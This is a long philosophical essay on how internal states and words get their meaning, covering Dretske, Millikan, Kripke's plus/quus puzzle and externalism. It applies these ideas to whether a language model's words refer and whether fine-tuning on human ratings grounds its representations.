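When we asked what the reward depended on, the answer favoured ripeness over blush, but the same question causes a problem for Dretske's own example. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) describes the wiring of the rat's box. When the experimenter closes a switch, the light comes on and a second switch connects the lever to the food dispenser. After training, the rat's brain state indicates that the light is on, but also that the second switch is closed, that pressing the lever will produce food, and even that the city's power grid is working. Stich was happy to rule out the power grid, but he saw no way to choose among the other three, because the choice was supposed to depend on a notion of function that Dretske never analysed.

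Suppose the bulb burns out while the second switch still works. Pressing the lever still produces food, so the light makes no difference to the reward once we know the state of the switch. By the test that favoured ripeness, the rat's state should mean something like "pressing will produce food" rather than "the light is on". The blush unit's activity should likewise mean "saying 'ripe' will earn +1", because the reward depends on ripeness only through the worker's choice of button. The difference matters when raters judge by the wrong cue.

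Dretske's theory did treat the reward separately. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identified a basic desire for something with that thing's tendency to strengthen links. On this account, the rat wants food and believes that the light is on. But "pressing will produce food" describes how things are rather than what the rat wants, so it could still be what the rat believes.

Tying a state's content more closely to its benefit also has strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection preserves the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state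 is about a place free of snorf. Pietroski thought it obvious that the kimu see red and like it. A defender of Millikan can accept the theory's result, but that makes it harder to reject the interpretation that the blush unit is about the worker's buttons.

### Mud, magnets and snakes

The blush unit might also mean something closer to the network than ripeness, such as a pattern of pixels. Light from a peach reaches the camera and forms that pattern, which activates the unit. The unit can indicate something about the peach only by indicating something about the pixels, so training that selected it for indicating facts about the peach seems to have selected it for indicating facts about the pixels too. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, where the peach is "distal" (far from the system) and the pixels are "proximal" (near it).

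Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that have tiny internal magnets. Oxygen is poisonous to them, and by following the earth's magnetic field lines, which slope downwards, they reach mud with little oxygen (Scientific American, *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*). If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have made an error only if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly. Dretske concluded that the bacteria are not a clear case of misrepresentation. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* describes a species that swims the other way, which casts doubt on the usual account of what this behaviour achieves.

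Being able to detect the same thing in more than one way might help settle what an internal state is about. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson explains Dretske's solution with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Both produce the same brain state, so the state isn't specifically about either one. It could still be about "the sight or the sound", so Dretske added learning. If the rat can also learn to recognise the snake by smell, and then by any number of further signs, no fixed list of sensations gives the state's content, but the snake stays the same as the list grows.

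This reply has been controversial since Barry Loewer discussed it in 1987. One worry is that every rat learns only finitely many signs before it dies, so someone could list them all. Garson answers that the list doesn't describe any mechanism's function. The mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever sensations the rat's learning recruits. But this description still mentions sensations and not snakes. To bring snakes into it, Garson has to explain why learning recruits one smell and not another. Presumably learning recruits a smell because it goes with snakes, but the smell also goes with getting bitten, which raises Stich's question again.

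Peter Schulte based a different solution on what psychologists call constancy mechanisms. A tennis ball looks about the same size as it flies towards you, even though its image on your retina grows. Because the brain produces the same state from many different retinal images, Schulte argued that the most natural cause of the state is the ball's real size rather than a long list of those images. Garson objected that this preference for natural causes was an extra rule added to get the right answer. Schulte replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that Garson's alternative has two fundamental problems, one empirical and one about changes in what a state responds to.

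The choice between these solutions matters for artificial networks. Once engineers fix the peach network's weights, it can't learn any new signs of ripeness. If content requires open-ended learning, two otherwise identical networks could differ in what their states are about merely because one of them can still learn. Schulte's approach avoids this, because a network with fixed weights can still recognise the same blush in morning and evening light.

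Open-ended learning can't be the whole answer for animals either. Some perceptual systems seem to be innate, and some psychologists think certain basic concepts are too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Dretske's 1986 proposal would prevent innate states from ever misrepresenting anything. By 1988 he seems to have no longer required learning for all content, though he still thought it necessary for the kind that explains behaviour. This leaves him without an account of how an innate state can be about a distant object. Millikan's account of the frog provides one. If she is right, reward is not the only way for a state to get a meaning.

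### Plus and quus

Even if we could settle that a word is about peaches and not pixels, any amount of feedback would fit more than one rule for using it. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. All your past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant *plus*.

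Suppose a program trains a network on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, automatically checking each answer to set the reward. For all 3,249 ordered pairs, the reward would be the same whether the program checked for plus or for quus. Training on larger numbers doesn't remove the ambiguity, because we can define another function that starts to differ from addition just beyond the largest sum used so far.

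Kripke had two objections to the reply that you meant *plus* because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. First, our dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Second, our dispositions include mistakes. A person who regularly forgets to carry a digit is adding badly, not correctly computing some other function. Treating all her dispositions as correct would bring back the disjunction problem.

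Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. Saying that you were following an instruction, such as "count out both piles and then count them together", doesn't help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about an individual considered alone makes it true that she means *plus*, but that we can describe when a community accepts someone as an adder.

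### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan replied in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). A male hoverfly hovers until a female passes, then darts off to intercept her. He turns through an angle that depends on the speed and direction of her image across his retina, instead of flying straight at her. His ancestors can only have faced a finite number of such movements, so their behaviour also fits a bent rule under which he stays where he is when the image moves at some speed that none of them ever met.

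Millikan argued that the hoverfly nevertheless has the purpose of following the ordinary rule. His ancestors caught females because their turns fitted the geometry of interception. The exception in the bent rule didn't contribute to their success, so it isn't part of what natural selection preserved. If a hoverfly meets the new speed and stays still, he fails to do what he is supposed to do. The purpose also doesn't depend on his dispositions, since a hoverfly with a damaged wing still has it.

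Millikan needed a further step to explain how a person can have the purpose of answering 125 when adding 68 and 57, because our ancestors' survival did not depend on that sum. She held that a learning mechanism has functions, and that what it produces can derive new functions from them. Someone who has learned to add can therefore have the purpose of answering 125 even if no one has ever added those two numbers before.

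This answers Kripke's point about simplicity. On Millikan's view, having a history that the ordinary rule explains is part of following that rule, rather than evidence that someone follows it. Her view also gives a definite answer about the network that learned to add. Suppose the program that checked its answers contained a line that rewarded 5 whenever a number in the sum was 57 or more, but no training sum ever triggered it. The line explains none of the rewards. If training selected for anything, it selected for addition, and the network is wrong if it answers 5 to 68 + 57, even though the program would have rewarded that answer.

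The sceptic can still ask why addition explains the past successes and computing quus doesn't, when both fit every case. Millikan has to assume that some explanations are better than others, whatever we think of them. Scientists assume this whenever they explain anything, so the assumption is reasonable, but a sceptic about meaning may reject it.

Her reply also helps less with the peach network than with the hoverfly. It removes rules such as "ripe until 2030 and unripe afterwards", because the exception played no part in training, but it doesn't choose between factors that did. Ripeness led the worker to press +1, and the press strengthened the link, so both help explain why the network now outputs "ripe". Better training can separate some rival meanings. For example, peaches that are soft but sour would show whether the network had only learned to detect softness. But if the worker is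 always right, no choice of peaches can separate "ripe" from "the worker will press +1". If the worker is sometimes wrong, the two differ, but the reward then follows the button press rather than the ripeness of the peach.

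## Do a language model's words refer before it gets any feedback?

In the peach network, only reward could link "ripe" to ripe peaches. But before any rater sees its answers, a language model has learned to predict text by people who grew, sold and ate peaches, and in that text "peach" already refers to peaches. If the word still refers to peaches when the model outputs it, feedback doesn't need to create that link.

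The case that a language model's words refer before it gets any feedback comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke made this view famous in the 1970s.

### How a name travels

Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On that theory, your use of "Barack Obama" refers to Obama because what you believe about the bearer of that name is true only of him.

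Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that people constantly refer to someone they know almost nothing about, or nothing true about. If a man's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb, he has a false belief about Einstein, not a true one about whoever did invent it. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) gives a similar case. Martha has lived for years without news from outside, and the first thing she hears about Obama is a conspiracy theorist's claim that he was not born in the United States. She can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive, and her questions are about Obama even though the one thing she has heard about him is false.

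In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes a name's reference, as parents do when they name a baby, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. A person who heard of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can refer to him even if they can't remember who mentioned him or distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. But Kripke added that when you pick up a name, you must intend to use it with the same reference as the person you heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain. Much of the dispute about language models concerns this condition.

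### Water, elms and beeches

Putnam made a similar case for general words. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches ours in every way people can see, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, speakers on both call their liquid "water" and believe the same things about it. Yet our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those are the liquids each group has been drinking and talking about. When chemists later discovered that water is H₂O, they learned something about water without changing what the word meant.

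Putnam also noticed how much speakers rely on each other. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. But if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", what he says is false, so his word must refer to beeches. Putnam argued that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever trees the experts count as beeches, and he called this the division of linguistic labour.

### The ants and the text message

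Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models using two cases, one adapted from Putnam. At a picnic, some ants leave a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. He found it in a one-sentence article, which is all he has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

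Luke's knowledge can't explain why his word "Peano" refers to Peano while the marks in the sand don't, because the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the word's natural history. Luke got "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and the marks in the sand have no such history.

Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and outputs the same sentence. A sceptic says that the model has only received strings of symbols, and that symbols alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories too. The model can't inspect those histories, but neither can Luke, who thinks his word leads back to the person who proved the theorem.

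Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a word can refer even if its user has recovered very little of its meaning. Their reply doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about data, which concerns what a learner can recover from text.

On this view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them. Mandelkern and Linzen offer some initial evidence that it does, since models take part in conversation in ordinary-looking ways. They suggest membership might also require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but relations between words are what models learn best. Or it might require intending to follow the community's use. Small children refer to things without thinking about communities, so this intention would have to be implicit, and they leave open whether a model can have it. They claim only that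 a natural history may be enough.

They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves and shows text. He gradually becomes fluent and writes "Get me out of here!" Most of us would say his words refer to things he has never seen. The story is good evidence that isolation from objects doesn't prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and nobody doubts that he wants to get out.

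### Why not oxygen?

Even the natural history of "water" may not single out one referent. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) asks why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

His argument depends on how explanations work. John has paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis get, and only one in ten of them. We can explain why John has it and José doesn't by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. That explanation would fail if José had untreated syphilis too. In the same way, the history of "water" explains why the word doesn't refer to XYZ, because XYZ played no part in that history. But oxygen was present every time anybody named, drank or pointed at water, so the history can't explain why the word refers to water rather than oxygen.

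Deferring to experts doesn't obviously help, because chemists who use "water" near H₂O are also using it near oxygen. They don't use the word only for pure samples, either. They ask for glasses of drinking water like everyone else, and in the laboratory they apply different standards of purity to a warm water bath and to an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer only to the right uses, perhaps those for pure samples, and the history alone doesn't determine which those are. This resembles the problem of whether the blush unit represents the peach or the pixels, which lie on the same causal path.

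A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that people solved this problem before there were models. English speakers wanted a word for the liquid, not for one of the elements in it. If the model inherits their word's reference, nobody has to settle the matter again. But this assumes that the model does inherit it, and Kripke explained that step by the new speaker's intention. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle stops a model's words from referring if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true. His objection leaves inherited reference possible, but shows that the argument needs support for the step from the text to the model.

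### Passing on a name without an intention

Koch tries to supply this step while assuming that language models have no mental states at all. He starts from the purpose of Kripke's condition, which was to exclude cases like the aardvark, where a speaker takes an existing name and uses it for something else. A person's intention to use a name as others do ensures continuity between their uses and hers. Once she has learned the name, she can say it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless she decides to change it. A language model without mental states can't decide to change it. Koch argues that the model doesn't need an initial intention either, because it is designed to predict the next token, which makes it use words as they occur in its training text and so ensures the same continuity.

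On Koch's account, a model's names get their reference in the first stage of training, before RLHF begins.

Koch extends the argument from names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples. For example, something is water if it is the same liquid as the samples in our rivers and glasses, whatever that liquid turns out to be. Koch also includes "gold", "tiger" and social terms such as "money". The argument doesn't cover words like "and", "every" and "perhaps", because they don't work this way.

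Koch's critics object most to his claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts do. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green points out that people use words to describe a beach ball in front of them, to apologise and to give warnings, and that a model without senses can't describe what it sees. But Koch's argument requires only that a name keep its referent, so it doesn't seem to need every use of the name to be alike.

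A harder worry to answer is that next-token prediction never checks what a word refers to, so it preserves reference only if reference goes along with patterns of use. Even among people, the two don't always go together. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and became the name of the island through a misunderstanding. He proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch thinks a version of this theory would also suit language models, with the statistics of the surrounding words in place of a speaker's beliefs. The model's "Madagascar" would then refer to whichever place was the main source of what people wrote under that name.

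### Which bat is in the window?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all such substitutes for intention. They argue that words have literal meanings only when a speaker with suitable intentions produces them, and that language models lack these intentions.

Their main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes that she means the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Yet most people would probably say that she has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation. When a model outputs the same sentence without any intention, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

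Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend their argument from ambiguous words to all words. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, so something about the speaker must determine which conventions she is following. Any set of marks also fits infinitely many possible languages. On their view, it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", even if she never thinks about conventions or languages.

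They give several reasons for thinking that a model has nothing comparable. It cuts text into tokens by frequency, not meaning, and it gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The vector is the same when it enters the network, but the network then changes it based on the rest of the sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. A model can therefore distinguish the two senses of "bat" internally. This doesn't explain what makes one of the clusters about mammals, but that question concerns the content of internal states rather than ambiguity.

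One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases suggests how a model's words could have a meaning even if nothing in the model determines it. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats the remark without knowing which kind of bat it is. Her word means whatever the first speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people rarely use ambiguous words this way, but for a language model it could be the normal case. But a model's sentence usually has no single first speaker. Its "bat" comes from thousands of writers, some of whom meant the animal and some the equipment.

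Green discusses the same problem with "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or to Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. A nearby mention of the four causes makes the philosopher the likely referent, but in some cases there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. It is reasonable to accept this, since a few indeterminate sentences don't make the others meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's answers seem meaningful because we pretend a competent speaker wrote them, much as we might read a sentence in an ant's trail. They call this ersatz meaning. But the ant's trail would have had the same shape if nobody had ever spoken English, whereas the model's answer wouldn't exist without the English speakers whose text it learned from. The two sides disagree about whether this dependence is of the right kind to make the model's words refer, so the comparison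 with the ant can't settle the question.

### What the designers intended

Another possibility is that the intentions come from the people who built the model. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that language models join Kripke's chains. He argues that training treats text as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers said. But he thinks a model's names can refer anyway.

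Wheeler argues that programmers designed language models to give true and relevant answers, and that when the design works, the answers are true and the names in them refer. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends an automatic message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking about either. The name refers because a customer once filled in a form and the bank set up a system to write to its customers. Similarly, a thermostat's display can state a true temperature because somebody designed it to. On this view, a duplicate of ChatGPT that came together by accident, without training on anyone's text, would state no truths.

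Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. These answers are weak evidence, since he grants that the model can't introspect and, according to its output, it was repeating published descriptions. His positive proposal doesn't depend on the answers, but under that proposal the model's words have only derived meaning, as the soft-drink machine's states do.

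The proposal also fits some stages of training better than others. Koch mentions that a model fresh from next-token prediction may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in text. At that stage, its designers have built something that continues documents, and they try to make it give true answers largely through later training, including feedback. On Wheeler's theory, part of what makes a model's names refer might therefore come only from that later training, though he doesn't say so.

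### Meaningful words and speakers who mean them

Green concludes that a language model's words are real words with their usual meanings, including "and" and "every", because the model is sensitive to grammar. The argument draws on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language and in line with its grammar. Suppose someone who knows no Swahili says "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog is barking"), aware only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. This is a phatic act, and the sentence can be true even though the speaker doesn't know what it means. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing it. Two other kinds of act require more. In a locutionary act the speaker also understands the sentence, and in an illocutionary act, such as a claim or a warning, she commits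 herself to it. Green takes no position on whether models can perform either.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, draws a related distinction between the content of mental states and the meaning of expressions in a public language. An English word has its meaning as part of a language that existed before the speaker. A model could therefore fail every test for having thoughts and still produce meaningful sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that only a speaker's mental states can connect a particular string to that language. The man who says "Mbwa anabweka" is at least a hard case for them, because no concept of a dog leads him to say "mbwa". They would probably say that he means to defer to Swahili speakers.

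A shared language can't by itself explain how a new name refers. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, begin by defending the idea that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, and that even their new sentences can inherit meaning from text that people wrote. They then raise a problem for this idea, which is that a model can use a new name for a new thing. For example, a peach breeder might ask a model to name the third seedling in row nine. The model proposes "Marrowby" and adds that Marrowby should be picked before the others. Nobody has used that name for that tree before, so the model has no earlier reference to inherit.

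Kripke allowed speakers to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks models could do this in principle. The words "third seedling in row nine" already refer, so they could pick out the tree. But something must also make the output an act of naming. The breeder could do that by adopting the name "Marrowby", which would then refer because of her. If the name referred before she read it, the simplest explanation would be that the model intended to name the tree. Lederman and Mahowald recognise that this would mean treating the model as having beliefs, desires and intentions. Anyone who thinks models only pass on meaning has to deny that the name referred before she read it, or find another explanation.

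If ordinary words inherit their reference, a model's sentence "The Elberta is a freestone peach" could still be about a real variety, and could be true, whatever is going on inside the model. A reader who relied on the sentence would not be making up its meaning. But it wouldn't follow that any state of the model represents Elbertas, or that the model is claiming anything about them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on their texts would have the same weights and outputs as ours. They use the case to argue against the suggestion that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept the case, because Twin Earth already shows that two speakers can be internally alike and refer to different things. But then the reference a model inherits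 from its training text makes no difference to what the model does. Next-token prediction would have produced the same sentence whatever "Elberta" refers to. Ratings could make a difference, because a rater who took the sentence to be about something other than peaches might check something else before approving it.

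## Do human ratings supply the missing link?

Suppose a language model writes "The Elberta is a freestone peach", which means that its flesh comes away easily from the stone. A rater looks the variety up and approves the sentence. The reward then depends partly on a fact about peaches. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that rewards like this can make some of a model's internal states be about the world, even if the model has learned only from text. They released the argument as a preprint in April 2023 and published a revised version in February 2026. It now runs roughly as follows:

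1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if selection has given it the function of carrying that information.
2. People's writing carries information about the things they write about, so the states of a model trained on it can carry that information too.
3. Fine-tuning for accurate answers selects some of these states because they carry it.
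4. Therefore, some internal states of fine-tuned models are about the world.

Suppose a state inside the model usually occurs when the text is about a freestone variety, and makes the word "freestone" more likely. Raters approve "freestone" for Elberta peaches and mark it down for clingstone varieties, whose flesh sticks to the stone. If the premises are true, training has given this state the function of indicating that a variety is freestone, so when the state occurs for a clingstone variety, the model misrepresents that variety as freestone.

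### Five things called grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of them. For the word "peach", they would be:

- **Referential grounding** connects the word to peaches.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to the look and feel of peaches, and to the movements of picking and biting one.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words, such as "fruit" and "orchard".
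- **Communicative grounding** is what two speakers do when they make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to stored information, such as an entry in a database of fruit.

Only referential grounding connects the word "peach" to actual peaches. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, whose content also needs explaining. For example, if a peach produces a pattern of activity in someone's visual system, we still have to explain what that pattern represents, just as we do for the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think Harnad's solution, which linked symbols to sensory images, left out the most important step.

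Harnad could answer that sensory images differ from dictionary entries because peaches cause the images. But then the causal connection is what matters, and a system without senses might have one of another kind. Relations between words don't supply such a connection, because indefinitely many sets of words could fit together equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that words like "and" may be an exception.

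### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph to separate having sensory data from being in touch with the world. Scientists fit it to millions of babies, and it records everything they see, hear, feel and do for the rest of their lives. Engineers cut the recordings into short clips, perhaps five seconds long, and train a network, the S-model, to predict each clip from the ones before it. The S-model could generate a convincing stretch of human experience, much as a language model generates text. Its states for the word "peach" would be closely linked to the fuzz, the smell and the movement of reaching up to a branch.

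The S-model has all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could require, but it has never encountered a peach. It has only received recordings of other people's encounters, just as a language model has only received their sentences. The recordings preserve much more about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree. If a language model's states can't be about peaches because the model has never touched one, then the S-model's states can't be about peaches either.

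Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that referential grounding depends on whether training selected a model's states for carrying information that led to success. Neither senses nor a body is sufficient. A model that takes in images may have learned only patterns of pixels. If engineers attach a finished language model to a robot, and the model only translates "pick the peach" into commands for a separate program that moves the arm, its states don't come to be about peaches just because the robot handles them. In a 2026 blog post, they suggest that training may be selecting states in the required way in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these systems on images, language and the robot's own movements together, so some states last because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended.

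The sensorigraph gives less support to the claim that senses and a body are not *necessary* for referential grounding. That claim depends on the numbered argument, because a text-only model is an example of grounding without senses or a body only if that argument succeeds. The babies could also reach for a thing and find out what happened, whereas the S-model only learned to predict what somebody else would experience. Fine-tuning by reward partly makes up for this, because the model produces its own answers and the training responds to them.

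### Does writing carry enough information?

Premise 2 uses "information" in a weak sense, in which smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Language carries information about the world in a similar way. For example, people usually mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite work by Liétard and colleagues, who predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' representations of them more accurately than chance. They don't think such a match is enough for content, since one can find some match between almost any two sets of things. But it does suggest that the models got information about places from text.

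A long journey can destroy it. Suppose half of all peach varieties are freestone, a text is right about a variety 90 per cent of the time, and the model's state matches the text 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the state matches the variety with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

With ten steps instead between the variety and the state, each with the same accuracy, the probability falls to about 0.55, little better than a coin toss. A model that learns from thousands of texts can do much better because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, although mistakes that writers copied from one another don't.

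In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that the world helped cause a model's states but denies that this is the causal connection theories of content need. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a language model's states do not follow changes in the world in this way. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use "outside" for somewhere lethal, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts in the weaker gravity. The model will keep recommending stepping outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

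The best reply is that many human thoughts are equally independent of what is happening now. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and their thoughts would stay the same if all enriched uranium vanished tonight. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these thoughts are still about uranium, and that a language model is one more link in the same chain of testimony. Likewise, if a settler on Mars absent-mindedly suggests a walk in the fresh air, the suggestion is mistaken but still about Mars. The model can also respond to news if somebody types it in.

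But a person who reads about uranium has already seen and handled other metals, whereas everything a text-only model has learned came through other people. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case. This difference doesn't refute premise 2, which requires information, not first-hand contact, but it could be a reason to make premise 1 more demanding.

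### Is training a form of selection?

In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière found it "less clear" that training involves the right kind of selection, and suggested that learning without selection might be enough. The abstract of the published version lists a history of selection as one of its two conditions, so the argument now depends more on how training works.

Natural selection needs a population. Frogs with better fly detectors leave more offspring than the others. But training usually makes small adjustments to the weights of a single network, a method called gradient descent, instead of selecting among rival networks. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *optimisation selective versus predictive* doubted that gradient descent is a selective process, since the other examples all involve variation and selection.

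Garson's account of biological functions offers a way to answer this. On this account, a trait can gain a function because it lasted when others did not, even if it left no copies. For example, a young brain forms more connections between its cells than it keeps, and their activity helps determine which ones last. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function, so Garson requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. The links in a neural network seem to meet this condition. If two units are active for the same peaches and the link from one already produces the right word, training has little error left to correct by strengthening the link from the other.

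There must also be a way to lose links. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose each step removes 1 per cent of a weight, and training adds 0.02 whenever the weight is useful. A weight that is useful at every step settles at 2, where the gain balances the loss. If it then stops being useful, it falls to about 0.013 after 500 steps. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) gives a similar account of training in general, in which a network retains information that training can reconstruct often enough to outlast forgetting.

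But fine-tuning may not put much pressure of this kind on states. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) reports experiments in which lack of reward during further training did not, by itself, erase any distinctions a network had already learned. Distinctions that no part of the training objective needed shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent of their original strength only under extreme weight decay over 50,000 steps. Even under the same weight decay, a network with an anchor to its earlier behaviour kept 64 per cent of the strength of distinctions that didn't show in its next-token predictions. RLHF usually includes such an anchor, the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

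This is a problem for premise 3 as Coelho Mollo and Millière state it in their post. They say that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry useful information. But if useless states also persist, the fact that a state persists is no evidence that training kept it because of what it indicates.

The premise is more plausible if it concerns a state's influence rather than its survival. The blush unit in the peach network was already there when training began, and reward strengthened its link to the word "ripe". Similarly, if a state that tracks freestone varieties leads to answers that score well in RLHF, it gains influence over what the model writes, because of the information it carries. RLHF involves variation and a process that favours some variants, although the variants are a model's different answers to a prompt rather than whole networks.

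For a theory of functions, the main requirement is that the outcome depend on what the state indicated. That requirement is met here, because this training would not have favoured the state if it had not correlated with freestone varieties. Someone who reserves "selection" for populations of organisms can still refuse to use the word here.

### New states or old ones?

If fine-tuning mainly gives existing states more influence, next-token prediction must have produced those states. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant mentions work by Hao and colleagues in which fine-tuning had less effect on a model's early layers than on its later ones. Fine-tuning may therefore have given states in the early layers little or no new function.

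States formed during next-token prediction can gain new functions when training on human ratings reuses them. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, and flight later became one of their functions because it helped the animals survive. On Dretske's account, such reuse is normal, since a state has to indicate something before reward can give it a function. But only the states whose role the reward changed gain a new function. The rest would keep whatever function next-token prediction had given them, and it's not obvious that this function has anything to do with peaches.

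Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish proximate from ultimate functions. A heart's proximate function is to contract, and its ultimate function is to pump blood by contracting. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on text. Its ultimate function is whatever it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as giving a true answer about a peach. They argue that fine-tuning for truthful answers gives a model an ultimate function that depends on the world, which makes it possible for the model to misrepresent the world.

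They have since argued, more tentatively, that next-token prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their main example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, so an internal state that tracks the position improves the predictions, and researchers have found such states in these models. But when writers repeat a popular mistake about a peach variety, a model predicts their text better by reproducing the mistake than by describing the fruit correctly. Training on prediction may therefore teach a model to track the board in the game, but to track what people tend to write when the text is about peaches.

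Even the board game may not be evidence of anything beyond text. The list of past moves determines the position, so a sceptic could say that the state only summarises the list. A defender could answer that someone playing blindfold chess also works out the position from a list of moves, and we readily say that she is thinking about the board.

In the 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière made a different argument for models without fine-tuning. If a prompt contains several colour words with their numerical codes, a large model can often give the code for a new colour word. They argued that the examples set a standard that depends on the actual colours, so the model can get a colour wrong. But the model's weights don't change, and it loses whatever it learned once it finishes responding. Cojocariu, replying to a 2025 version, still counts this among their arguments, but they don't use it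 in the 2026 post.

### Is the function only borrowed?

Cojocariu agrees that training is a form of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog goes hungry if its fly detector responds to shadows, so it suffers from its own errors. Similarly, a child learning the word "hot" may get burned. A language model that is wrong about peaches only gets a lower score, and that score comes from a rater who compares the model's sentence with what she believes. Cojocariu concludes that training selects for acceptable language, and that any connection with the world is borrowed from the rater.

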